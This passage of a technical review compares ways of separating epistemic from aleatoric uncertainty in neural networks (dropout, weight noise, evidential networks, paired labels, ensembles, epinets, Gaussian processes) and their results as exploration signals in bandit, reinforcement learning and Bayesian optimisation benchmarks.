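Active learning on five data sets gave mixed results. The models started with 1,024 labelled examples and chose 1,024 more by variance. The decoupled versions had lower prediction error in seven of ten comparisons, but never by much more than 1%. With TabICL, they did slightly worse on two of the data sets.

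These comparisons changed the training labels and the exploration score together, so some of the gain may come from better predictions rather than from the score. The network also learned to separate ignorance from randomness on synthetic tasks, so it may not recognise real noise that is very different from the normally distributed noise in those tasks. Bergna and colleagues leave open when the assumption transfers to real data.

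### What a second outcome reveals

Like joint predictions, repeated outcomes can determine the split without such assumptions, because the covariance between two outcomes of the same option, given the data so far, equals the epistemic variance.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains this with X-rays. A model gives many scans a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. Every scan may be truly ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly on each, or half may be clear positives and half clear negatives that the model cannot tell apart. With one label per scan, both cases give equal numbers of positive and negative labels, and no amount of data distinguishes them. If two doctors label each scan, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

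Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. The model learns from pairs of independent answers to the same question, predicting the first answer and then the second with the first in view. If p(y) is the probability of answer y, and p(y | y) is its probability once the first answer was also y, the epistemic variance of that probability is

p(y)[p(y | y) − p(y)]

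For truly ambiguous scans, the first label does not help predict the second, so the result is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For clear scans that the model cannot distinguish, the result is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, the largest possible value. If seeing one positive label raised the probability of another to 0.7, the result would be 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.1.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, this variance equals the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities, averaged over inputs the model treats alike. This result does not require the true function to belong to the model's class, whereas a Bayesian posterior does. In their example, the function varied too quickly in one region for the models to follow. With plenty of data, an ensemble and a Gaussian process both gave low uncertainty there despite being wrong, while the pair method's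 variance was close to the true squared error.

The guarantee has a serious limit for a search, because calibration is an average over inputs like those in the training data, and a search most needs to assess options unlike any it has tried. Collecting pairs also requires an extra trial, and some outcomes happen only once, such as a patient's health outcome, an example Ahdritz and colleagues give. Where repeats are available, two labels are enough for measures based on variance, but measures such as entropy may need more. The number of examples their correction procedure needs grows exponentially with the number of labels per input.

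A weaker check needs only one label per input, but it does not test the spread of the predicted distribution. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) defines *epistemic calibration* to mean that, among all inputs for which a model predicts the same distribution over probabilities, the frequency of positive labels matches that distribution's mean. A model could predict that every ambiguous scan is either certainly positive or certainly negative, with equal chances, and still pass if half of those scans are positive, because the mean is 50%.

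### Evidential networks

An evidential network directly predicts a distribution over probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, it can output the two parameters of a beta distribution, which act like counts of positive and negative evidence. When both counts are 1, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the standard deviation is 0.29. Raising both counts to 100 concentrates the distribution around 0.5 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.035.

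A single label cannot distinguish these two predictions, because both give it a 50% chance. If the network is trained to maximise the probability of one label per input, the loss depends only on the ratio of the counts. The total count, which is supposed to represent the amount of evidence, must come from something else, such as a penalty the designer adds or the way the network generalises.

In Johnson and colleagues' illustration, a well-known evidential method gave high uncertainty in a region where it had plenty of data and fitted the function well. They attribute this to a bias in the method's training objective. This is one small example, but the reason for the failure is general. An evidential network's uncertainty can help flag unfamiliar inputs, but it does not reflect the number of observations unless the training objective makes it do so.

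### Distributions of returns

In distributional reinforcement learning, an agent predicts the distribution of its long-run return instead of only the average. This has improved results on standard benchmarks, but *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against using the predicted spread for exploration, using the coin example described earlier. The table gives figures for this example with a coin that lands heads half the time, assuming that every bias was equally plausible at the start.

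| Flips | Standard deviation of belief about the bias | Standard deviation of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | not determined by the data |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

An agent that explored in proportion to the last column would find the coin as interesting after 10,000 flips as after 100.

*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that represent the return by its quantiles. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, the lower half of the quantiles settles at 0 and the upper half at 1, so their variance is 0.25. For an action the agent has never tried, the quantiles are extrapolations, like the output of a variance head, so their variance mixes noise with ignorance.

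Clements and colleagues therefore train two extra networks, A and B, as members of an anchored ensemble. With qᵢ as the value of quantile i, they estimate

- the epistemic variance as half the average of (qᵢᴬ − qᵢᴮ)²,
- and the aleatoric variance as the covariance of qᵢᴬ and qᵢᴮ across the quantiles.

For the familiar coin, both networks give the same quantiles, so the estimates are 0 for ignorance and 0.25 for randomness. If network A puts every quantile of an untried action at 0 and network B puts them all at 1, the estimates are 0.5 for ignorance and 0 for randomness. Two networks give only a rough estimate for any one action, but Clements and colleagues prove that both formulas are correct on average over draws from the posterior.

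Their agent explores by Thompson sampling with the epistemic part. On five simplified Atari games, it clearly outperformed an agent that learned the same quantiles but explored with random actions. The two agents differed only in how they chose actions, so this is good evidence for the epistemic estimate. However, the estimate covers only one step ahead, not the whole future return.

The aleatoric estimate was useful for caution. In a small grid with a windy cliff, agents avoided actions with high aleatoric variance. An agent that used the variance of a single network's quantiles instead took longer to find the safe path and fell more often, because it also avoided actions it had not learned about. In both experiments, the separation came from disagreement between two networks, so the method is a small ensemble of distributional models.

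### Dropout

Dropout switches off random units during training to help prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on at prediction time and treating the variation between repeated predictions for the same input as epistemic uncertainty. They derived this from a form of variational inference, in which dropout training fits a simple distribution over weights to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. One advantage of the method is that it works with networks already trained with dropout.

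Lemma 1 of *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows that the spread of a dropout network's predictions need not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose that the dropout rate is fixed and that training minimises the average loss plus a fixed penalty on the weights. Copying every observation 100 times leaves the average loss unchanged, and therefore the best weights too. The distribution of the random masks also stays the same, so the spread of the predictions is identical. In the linear model, 100 times as many observations would reduce the epistemic variance about a hundredfold.

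A network with a single weight w illustrates the lemma. Each pass keeps the unit with probability 0.9 and otherwise predicts 0. If the observed outcomes average 1, the loss is smallest at w = 1, so the prediction is 1 in 90% of passes and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 identical units that contribute equally to the prediction, the best weights give a standard deviation of about 0.03. The next table compares these standard deviations with the exact posterior's when the noise and prior variances are both 1.

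| Observations | Exact posterior | Dropout, 1 unit | Dropout, 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 99 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 9,999 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The spread depends on the number of units, not the number of observations. It is also proportional to the average outcome, so an option whose outcomes average zero would seem perfectly understood.

Gal and Ghahramani's derivation makes the penalty inversely proportional to the number of observations, so copying the data does change the fit. In the example, though, the weaker penalty allows a larger weight, which slightly increases the spread.

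Gal and Ghahramani's own reinforcement learning test shows a strength and a weakness of dropout. A simulated agent moved around a plane, collecting red circles and avoiding green ones. With Thompson sampling by dropout, it reached an average reward of 1 within 25 training batches after a random start, while an agent that explored with random actions needed 175. After about 1,000 batches, the dropout agent seemed to do worse, which Gal and Ghahramani attribute to its still sampling random moves. The lemma would predict this continued randomness. The agent also drew a new dropout mask for every action, whereas deep exploration requires keeping the same random draw for a whole episode.

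The spread can still be useful for comparing inputs. When Gal and Ghahramani extrapolated a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the spread of a ReLU network grew with distance from the data, though a tanh network's spread stayed bounded. In Vashishtha's ring experiment, dropout also gave higher uncertainty in the hole than on the ring. But a fixed dropout rate does not tie the size of the spread to the amount of data.

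The usual reply is to tune the dropout rate. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) agree that the rate must fall towards zero as data accumulate, and they learn it by gradient descent. Their objective is the average loss plus a KL penalty divided by the number of observations, n. The penalty pulls the rate towards 0.5, where the masks are most random, and the loss pulls it towards zero. Copying the data increases n and so weakens the penalty, which means the lemma no longer applies.

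In one test, they trained networks with three layers of 1,024 units on noisy points from a straight line. The learned rates were near 0.5 with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty fell as the data grew, while the estimated noise approached its true value.

The spread may still shrink at the wrong speed. In the one-weight example with a very weak prior, minimising this objective gives a dropout rate of

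1/(1 + exp(nȳ²/2))

where ȳ is the average outcome. With nine observations that average 1, the rate is 0.011 and the standard deviation is 0.10, a third of the correct value. With 99 observations, the standard deviation is practically zero, when it should be 0.10. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that a tuned rate comes with no guarantee about how fast the approximation improves or how far it is from exact inference. An agent that uses it for Thompson sampling could therefore explore too much or stop too soon.

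### Learned noise on the weights

DeepMind's 2017 method NoisyNets adds noise to the weights instead of switching off units. Each noisy weight is μ + σε, where ε is a fresh random number, and ordinary training adjusts both μ and σ. Learning σ doesn't guarantee that it will settle at the right level of uncertainty.

The training loss gives it no reason to. For a single weight that is also the prediction, the expected squared error is

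E[(y − μ − σε)²] = E[(y − μ)²] + σ²

which is smallest at σ = 0, for one observation as for a million. This is the same reason that squared error failed to pass on uncertainty in value learning. With a learning rate of 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss, each training step reduces σ by 1% on average. After 1,000 steps, less than a hundredth of a percent is left, even if all the steps used the same ten observations.

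The noise can still help an agent explore. It persists in weights that training has barely changed, so it is larger for unfamiliar actions at first, and its decline replaces a hand-written schedule for reducing random exploration. But the decline depends on the number of training steps and the learning rate. In large networks, where many weights interact, the noise scale σ may fall more slowly or not at all.

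As with dropout, the training objective lacks a term that weighs the noise against a prior according to the number of observations. Adding the KL penalty from the variational last layer to this one-weight model gives the correct variance, 1/(n + 1). Noise inside a network can therefore represent ignorance, but only when the training objective includes such a term.

### The noisy television

Confusing noise with ignorance is especially costly for curiosity-driven agents, as the noisy-TV problem showed. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker and colleagues compared several bonuses that such agents can pay themselves:

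- *Prediction error* rewards the agent when its forecast of the next observation is wrong. One version forecasts raw pixels, and another forecasts learned features that are meant to describe only what the agent can affect.
- *Random network distillation* trains one network to copy the output of a fixed random network, and rewards observations for which the copy is poor.
- *Ensemble disagreement* rewards differences between the forecasts of several networks.
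- *Noise-corrected error*, their own method, is the prediction error minus a multiple of the variance that the network predicts.

The first environment was a set of small rooms joined by doors, with one action whose only effect was to replace about half of the next observation with random values. The second consisted of the video games Mario and Space Invaders, with an extra action that showed random photographs. In the games, the agents trained on the bonus alone.

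| Bonus | Rooms with television | Games with television |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel prediction error | trapped | trapped |
| Feature prediction error | not reported | trapped |
| Random network distillation | trapped | trapped |
| Ensemble disagreement | kept exploring | trapped |
| Noise-corrected error | kept exploring | kept exploring |

Two of these failures are surprising. In random network distillation, the target has no noise, since the fixed network always gives the same output for the same image. But each random image is a new input, so the copy keeps making errors. Disagreement within an ensemble should disappear once the members have learned the average image, and in the rooms they seem to have learned it quickly enough. But in Mario, ensembles did even worse when the television showed random pixels instead of photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that such estimates fail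 when the trap contains very many new states.

Noise also makes genuine epistemic uncertainty fall more slowly. In the linear model with a wide prior, the epistemic variance after n trials is s²/n, so an option with 100 times the noise variance needs 100 times as many trials to reach the same certainty. An agent with a correct epistemic bonus would eventually leave the television, but perhaps not before it runs out of trials.

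Subtracting the predicted variance works because a forecast's expected squared error is the noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean. Once the network has learned the average image and its variance, the squared error minus the predicted variance averages about zero. Mavor-Parker and colleagues confirmed this with pairs of handwritten digits, in which a 0 was always followed by the same image and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary network kept giving the random pairs a larger bonus, while their network learned to give both kinds of pair the same bonus.

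In the main experiments on the games, the agents subtracted twice the predicted variance, which more than removed the noise, so a fully learned television gave a negative bonus and repelled them. Subtracting the variance only once also avoided the trap in Mario, so the doubling was not essential. In the rooms, the factor multiplying the logarithm in the variance loss mattered much more. Its natural value is 1. At 0.1, the best predicted variance is ten times the true squared error, and the agent visited 92 new states with the television present. At 1, it visited only 5. The method therefore needed to overestimate the noise there, possibly because the observations were sparse.

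The correction is also least reliable for unfamiliar inputs, where exploration matters most. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted variance can be wrong for these inputs. If it is too high, the agent loses its incentive to visit them.

Such traps also occur without an artificial television. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves the maze. An agent with the feature-based bonus learned to drive in and out forever while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither where the banks would move nor how the dynamite would explode. Adding the noise correction stopped this behaviour.

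### Uniform noise and noise that varies by state

Total uncertainty does not always mislead. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare the entropy of the predicted outcome with the expected information gain, which is that entropy minus the average entropy that would remain if the model's parameters were known. For normal distributions with epistemic variance σ² and noise variance s², the information gain is

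½ log(1 + σ²/s²)

If s² is the same everywhere, both measures rise with σ² and rank the options identically. If s² varies, their rankings can differ completely, as option C shows.

| Option | Epistemic variance | Noise variance | Total variance | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 9 | 9.1 | 0.006 |

A and B have equal noise, so A ranks above B on either measure. C ranks above both on total variance, although a trial of C would provide almost no information.

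Uniform noise does not change which option looks most uncertain, which is enough for a learner that chooses by uncertainty alone. But a UCB search also weighs predicted value, and the noise makes it greedier by shrinking the differences between uncertainty bonuses. With κ = 1, option A's bonus exceeds option B's by 0.68 using epistemic standard deviations, but by only 0.37 using total standard deviations. If B's predicted value were 0.5 higher than A's, the search would try A using epistemic standard deviations and B using total ones.

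Caron and colleagues tested both bonuses on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In one version the noise was uniform, and in the other it was stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. The agents planned with an ensemble and had 1,000 steps to reach the top.

| Bonus | Solved with uniform noise | Solved with varying noise |
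|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 17 of 20 runs | 18 of 20 runs |
| Entropy of the prediction | 10 of 20 runs | 8 of 20 runs |

Total uncertainty did much worse even when the noise was uniform, and varying the noise made little further difference. Caron and colleagues point to approximation errors in the predicted entropy, which can differ between states even if the true noise does not. Another likely cause is that the agent keeps receiving a bonus at every step, which gives it less reason to reach the top and end the episode. In a separate run with random actions, the information gain fell towards zero as the model learned, while the entropy levelled off well above zero.

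## Which representation has explored best in bandits, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning?

Most experiments so far compare a new method with a few others that its inventors chose and tuned. Benchmarks in which one team tests many representations under the same conditions are less common, but they rank the methods more fairly. The top-ranked method varies between these benchmarks, mainly because their tasks differ in how much exploration they require and how many observations they allow.

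### Approximate posteriors on real data and on a wheel

*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared about a dozen approximate posteriors for Thompson sampling in contextual bandits. It predates random prior functions and the epinet, so its ranking covers only older methods.

"Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown" turned eight data sets into bandit problems. In one, the learner sees 22 attributes of a mushroom and decides whether to eat it. Eating a safe mushroom gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives 5 or −35 with equal probability, and declining gives 0. In others, the learner classifies the forest cover at a site (Covertype) or the state of a space shuttle's radiators (Statlog). All neural methods used the same network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and by default trained it on 20 or 100 mini-batches after every 20 choices. Most methods had three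 versions, one with settings guessed in advance and two with settings tuned on the mushroom or Statlog data.

Riquelme and colleagues also designed the wheel bandit, which lets the experimenter set how much exploration a task requires. The context is a random point in a disc of radius 1, and there are five actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0, except in an outer ring, where one of them, depending on the quadrant, gives about 50. The ring begins at radius δ, so a fraction 1 − δ² of the contexts fall in it.

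Every learner starts by trying each action three times. If 10% of contexts fall in the ring, there is a 74% chance that none of these trials yields the large reward. A greedy learner then has no reason to try anything but action 1.

The next table shows the regret of the untuned versions as a percentage of the regret of random choice, averaged over 50 runs. The last three columns are for wheel bandits with different shares of contexts in the ring.

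| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Ring 75% | Ring 10% | Ring 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy network | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 25 | 105 | 104 |
| Network with some random actions | 5.0 | 2.1 | 27.4 | 5 | 85 | 101 |
| Bayesian last layer | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 1 | 11 | 53 |
| Bootstrap with ten networks | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 6 | 103 | 102 |
| Dropout | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 44 | 108 | 104 |
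| Variational inference over the weights | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 8 | 102 | 103 |
| Noise added to the weights | 2.8 | 1.5 | 26.8 | 22 | 110 | 103 |
| Gaussian process | 11.5 | 3.9 | 46.3 | 4 | 65 | 96 |
| Linear model with exact posterior | 6.1 | 7.6 | 34.4 | 1 | 10 | 43 |

With a 10% ring, the Bayesian last layer had about a tenth of the regret of the other untuned networks in the table. A learner that always takes action 1 can score above 100 because it never earns the large reward, while random choice earns it in a fifth of the rounds in the ring. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the bootstrapped networks mostly made similar predictions and kept choosing action 1. These networks had no prior functions to keep their predictions different.

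The noise on the weights failed for a different reason. The learner scales it to match the effect of a fixed schedule of random actions, so its size does not depend on how much data supports a prediction.

The linear model did as well as the Bayesian last layer on the wheel, although the reward is not linear in the context. One likely reason is that a wrong choice inside the ring's inner edge loses only 0.2 in reward, so a prediction that rises towards the correct quadrant is good enough. The same linear model scored 103 with a 10% ring when it chose greedily. This is strong evidence that sampling from the posterior caused the difference, because the greedy and sampling versions used the same class of functions.

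On the real data, exploration mattered much less. The greedy network had lower regret than the Bayesian last layer on Covertype and on a data set of joke ratings (70 against 75 on the latter). Among about 50 entries, the untuned Bayesian last layer had an average rank of 22, the bootstrap 22.4 and the network that took some random actions 23.6. A version of the linear model with an exact posterior had the best average rank, 13.9. Riquelme and colleagues conclude that the randomness of training often provided enough exploration. The changing contexts probably helped too, since they lead even a greedy learner to try different actions.

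### When the uncertainty lags behind the data

Variational inference ranked between 34 and 40, near the bottom. The version in this benchmark gives each weight its own normal distribution and learns the means and variances by gradient descent. To find out why it did badly, Riquelme and colleagues applied it to a linear model, for which the best distribution of this kind has a closed form. Longer training lowered its regret, but never to the level of the closed-form solution. The amount of training affected regret far more than using the closed-form approximation instead of the exact posterior did.

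The reason is that a learner acts on its uncertainty before training has finished. In the earlier example, the two arms' expected rewards differ by 0.2. After 100 trials of each, each arm's posterior standard deviation should be 0.1, and Thompson sampling should pick the worse arm 8% of the time. If the standard deviation started at 1 and training has moved it only halfway to 0.1, it is 0.55, and the learner picks the worse arm 40% of the time. Training to convergence before every choice would fix this, but takes too much computation. A Bayesian last layer avoids the problem because it computes the posterior exactly for the current features.

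The benchmark also compared two ways of ignoring correlations between weights. One keeps the diagonal of the matrix A and inverts it, as the diagonal version of NeuralUCB does. The other inverts the full matrix and keeps the diagonal of the result. For the linear model, the first gave almost the same regret as the exact posterior (7.5 against 7.6 on Statlog, and 34.4 for both on Covertype). The second gave a regret of 51 on Statlog and 95 on Covertype, which is barely better than random choice.

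A small calculation explains the gap. Suppose an option depends equally on 30 weights, each with a derivative of 1, and that the noise variance and ridge strength are both 1. After n trials of that option, the variances are

- 30/(1 + 30n) for the exact posterior,
- 30/(1 + n) if the learner keeps the diagonal and then inverts,
- and 30 − 30n/(1 + 30n) if it inverts and then keeps the diagonal.

After 99 trials these are 0.01, 0.3 and 29. The trials determine the sum of the weights but leave each weight uncertain, and the last formula adds up these uncertainties as if they were independent. The learner therefore keeps exploring an option whose value is already almost certain.

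A poor approximate posterior also affects which data the learner collects. If it makes the learner repeat one bad action, the approximation may become accurate for that action, while both the approximate and exact posteriors stay near the prior for the others. The two then look similar even though regret is already high, so comparing them on the learner's own data can hide the failure.

### Joint predictions go with better decisions

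The newer *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), from a team at DeepMind, compares a plain network, dropout, ensembles with and without random priors, the epinet, and a hypermodel, which generates a network's weights from a random index. After the team tuned all six on synthetic classification problems, most made about equally good predictions for single inputs, but their joint predictions for ten inputs differed clearly in quality.

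The next test ran each network on a bandit with 1,000 actions, each described by 100 random numbers. A hidden random network determined the probability that an action would give a reward of 1 instead of 0. Over 50,000 rounds and 30 random seeds, the epinet had the lowest regret at every stage of the run. It also used orders of magnitude less computation than the large ensembles.

Across methods and seeds, performance in the bandit had a correlation of 0.73 with the quality of joint predictions (90% interval 0.65 to 0.81) and −0.01 with the quality of single-input predictions (−0.23 to 0.21).

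An example from the same paper shows why single-input predictions can be useless for exploration. All actions but one are known to pay 1 with a probability of 50% each time. The remaining action either always pays 1 or never does, and the two cases are equally likely. The predicted probability of success on a single trial is therefore 50% for every action. With 1,000 actions, a learner that uses only these predictions and breaks ties at random would need 1,000 rounds on average to try the informative action. A joint prediction for two trials is enough to identify that action immediately, because the probability of two successes is 50% for it and 25% for the others.

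The correlation is weaker evidence than its narrow interval suggests. The many points come from only six designs, and the designs with random priors could do well at both tasks for some other reason. The prediction problems and the bandit also use similar random networks to generate their data.

The second set of tests avoids this overlap by running the same six designs on bsuite, a collection of small reinforcement learning tasks that isolate particular skills and do not use random networks to generate their data. Designs with better joint predictions again scored higher overall, but the quality of single-input predictions was not strongly related to the score. The designs differed most on Deep Sea, the grid version of the chain problem, where only the epinet and the ensemble with random priors reliably solved the large grids. The hypermodel explored better than the plain network but failed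 on the hardest tasks. Dropout and the ensemble without priors performed much like the plain network.

The epinet was somewhat less robust than the other designs to changes in reward size. For every design with a prior, the team used 100 steps of random actions to set the scale of the prior functions, since one fixed scale might not suit every task. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* did not test Bayesian last layers or gradient-based methods, so it does not show how the epinet would compare with the winner on the wheel.

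### Bayesian optimisation with few observations

Bayesian optimisation usually has far fewer observations than these bandits, and its standard surrogate, the Gaussian process, is a strong baseline. Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, compared it with six neural surrogates:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate way to sample all the weights from their posterior
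- a cheaper version of HMC that works on small batches of data
- an ensemble of five networks, each trained on a random 80% of the data
- the linearised Laplace approximation
- deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on learned features
- an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process whose fixed kernel comes from the network's architecture

The finite networks had three hidden layers of 128 units, and all seven surrogates used expected improvement. On six standard test functions, HMC and the Gaussian process did about equally well, and HMC did best on the ten-dimensional Ackley function, which has many local optima. The ensemble was consistently worse than the others. Results on six practical problems were mixed. Neural surrogates did much better than the Gaussian process at planning pest control, but the Gaussian process found the best settings for mobile phone masts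 and for a lunar lander.

The infinitely wide network was clearly best on high-dimensional problems, including a search over the more than 6,000 weights of a small image classifier. Its kernel needs almost no fitting to the data, which is an advantage when observations are scarce.

Li and colleagues tested whether a surrogate's success came from its predictions or its uncertainty by building hybrids that took the mean from one model and the uncertainty from another. In higher dimensions, the best hybrid of HMC and the Gaussian process used HMC's mean and the Gaussian process's uncertainty. Combining the infinitely wide network's mean with the Gaussian process's uncertainty also beat the plain Gaussian process on a range of problems. In these cases the networks helped by predicting better, and their uncertainty was often the weaker part. The image classifier was an exception, because there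 the infinitely wide network had both the better mean and the better uncertainty.

The ensemble failed because its five networks converged to similar weights when there were few observations, so less data could produce less disagreement rather than more. Changing the number of networks made little difference. The ensemble did much better on a 200-dimensional function, where the search started with 2,000 observations and ended with 3,000, but standard benchmarks in Bayesian optimisation rarely exceed about 600. The ensemble had no random prior functions, which might have kept its networks from converging.

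Li and colleagues found the linearised Laplace approximation unreliable, but Kristiadi and colleagues judged it more favourably. They compared it with a Gaussian process on two functions of two variables and on a 784-dimensional task, which was to reproduce an image of a handwritten digit using only each candidate's distance from that image. On the image task, the Gaussian process did no better than random search, while the Laplace surrogates came close to the target within a few iterations. A convolutional network, which suits images, gave more consistent results than a fully connected one.

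Kristiadi and colleagues credit the accurate predictions of the underlying networks. They did not test the same networks without an uncertainty estimate, so the experiment does not show how much the Laplace approximation contributed. Their networks, with 50 units per layer, were also smaller than those of Li and colleagues. When Li and colleagues tried a network of about this size, the Laplace surrogate improved slightly, especially on the practical problems. Proposing a point took longer with the Laplace surrogate than with the Gaussian process, but the latter ran out of memory after about 800 iterations.

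### Searches with simpler surrogates

If networks help mainly through their predictions, a search might not need an uncertainty estimate. Koratikere and Leifsson (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network-based Blackbox Optimization*, tested this with a method called SNBO. It generates many random variations of the best point so far, keeps a well-spread subset, and evaluates the one that an ordinary network predicts will have the best value. The variations become larger after three successes in a row and smaller after a run of failures.

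The other methods included a Gaussian process, the infinitely wide network, and TuRBO, which restricts a Gaussian process to a region around the best point. Another, DYCORS, uses a simpler surrogate and also has no uncertainty estimate. The next table gives the median result of ten runs after 1,000 evaluations, on 50-dimensional functions with a minimum of 0.

| Method | Ackley | Rastrigin | Levy | Minutes per run on Ackley |
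|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNBO | 0.23 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| DYCORS | 3.0 | 227 | 9.5 | 32 |
| TuRBO | 5.0 | 175 | 9.6 | 6 |
| Gaussian process | 4.7 | 430 | 9.5 | 36 |
| Infinitely wide network | 7.0 | 458 | 6.5 | 30 |

SNBO had the best median result in eight of nine tests with 10 to 50 dimensions. Its exploration counts as dithering in this report because its random variations don't depend on where data are missing. But it is far more efficient than picking points at random, because the range of the variations is adjustable and the network selects among them.

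SNBO may do better on these test functions than it would on other problems. When choosing its spread-out subset, SNBO favours points far from the boundary of the search space. With the usual bounds, the minima of Ackley and Rastrigin lie exactly at the centre, and the minimum of Levy is close to it. The functions also have no noise. In a noisy problem, one lucky outcome could move the whole search to a poor region, because SNBO centres its variations on the point with the best observed value.

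*Taking the GP Out of the Loop* (Bafna, Jadhav and Sweet, 2025) keeps the uncertainty estimate but replaces the network or Gaussian process with a weighted average of the ten nearest observations. The surrogate treats each observation as an independent estimate whose variance is the noise variance plus a constant times its squared distance from the new point. With up to 50,000 observations, the method proposed points 10 to 100 times faster than TuRBO with no loss of solution quality.

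This estimate is correctly large far from the data, but it stops shrinking in well-explored places. Once the learner has tried a point ten times, all ten neighbours lie at distance zero, and the estimated epistemic variance stays at a tenth of the noise variance even after 100 trials, when it should be a hundredth. The error matters little in a continuous space where the search seldom repeats a point, but it would matter in a bandit with a few noisy arms.

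Replacing true evaluations with a neural ensemble's predictions can also make a search worse. In *Artificial Neural Networks as Surrogate Models in Black Box Optimization*, Zim and Holeňa (2026) combined CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that repeatedly samples and ranks candidates, with five bootstrapped networks anchored to their initial weights. On 24 test functions with 2 to 10 dimensions, the combination never significantly beat plain CMA-ES or three versions with simpler surrogates. On the five-dimensional Rastrigin function, it failed in all 15 runs, while plain CMA-ES succeeded in all 15. The search ranked candidates by the ensemble's average prediction and ignored its disagreement, so the result is evidence against the networks' predictions when data are scarce but does not test their uncertainty estimates.

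### The methods side by side

The next table combines these results with evidence from earlier sections. Compute per decision includes training only when the method needs extra training before each choice.

| Method | What it treats as random | Behaviour far from data | Cost per decision | Best evidence for | Best evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient features, linearised Laplace | All weights, near the trained network | Standard deviation keeps growing in ReLU networks | A gradient per option and a very large matrix, or its diagonal | Found a 784-pixel image where a Gaussian process failed | Unreliable on standard optimisation problems |
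| Bayesian last layer | Output weights | Uncertain only if the features look unfamiliar | One pass and a small matrix | About a tenth of other networks' regret on the wheel with a 10% ring | Failed on Deep Sea, lost to a greedy network on Covertype |
| Perturbed refitting | Noise on past outcomes | No spread without a prior draw | A refit to the whole history | Matched full-matrix NeuralUCB on synthetic bandits | No comparison with the same network without noise |
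| Ensemble without priors | Initial weights, sometimes the data sample | Members may agree | One pass per member, or one in total for Thompson sampling | Good on Statlog and with thousands of observations | Stuck on the wheel, poor with few observations |
| Ensemble with random priors | Fixed random functions as well | Disagreement depends on the prior's scale | Same as without priors | Solved large Deep Sea tasks | Many networks to train, scale needs tuning |
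| Epinet | A random index | Depends on a small fixed random network | One pass and a small extra network | Lowest regret with 1,000 actions | Sensitive to the size of rewards |
| Dropout | Which units are active | Often larger, but not tied to the amount of data | One pass | Average rank of 20 after tuning on mushrooms | Like a plain network on bsuite |
| Variational inference over the weights | Each weight separately | Depends on how far training has converged | One pass, after long training | Better than a greedy network on mushrooms | Among the worst average ranks in bandits |
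| HMC | All weights | Depends on the prior and the architecture | A long sampling run after new data | Beat the Gaussian process on ten-dimensional Ackley | Impractical for large networks |
| Infinitely wide network | The whole function, with a fixed kernel | Depends on the kernel | Grows steeply with observations | Best in Li and colleagues' high-dimensional tests | Lost to a Gaussian process on Ackley and Rastrigin |
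| Gaussian process | The whole function | Returns to the prior | Grows steeply with observations | Best uncertainty in several hybrids | Weak in high dimensions with standard settings |
| Network without uncertainty | Nothing, but the search varies its candidates | No signal | One pass per candidate | Best median in eight of nine SNBO tests | Greedy version stuck on the wheel |

### Why the rankings change

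The number of dimensions matters because the standard kernel of a Gaussian process compares inputs by distance, which becomes less informative as dimensions are added. Li and colleagues measured the log probability that a Gaussian process and an infinitely wide network each assigned to 1,000 random points from the Ackley function. The Gaussian process fitted better with 20 dimensions (−1,657 against −2,070), but the infinitely wide network fitted better with 50 (−2,316 against −2,789).

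Part of this gap came from a default setting. The Gaussian process tested by Koratikere and Leifsson instead assumes that functions vary more slowly along each dimension as the number of dimensions grows. With this change, it beat the infinitely wide network on Ackley and Rastrigin at every size but still lost on Levy.

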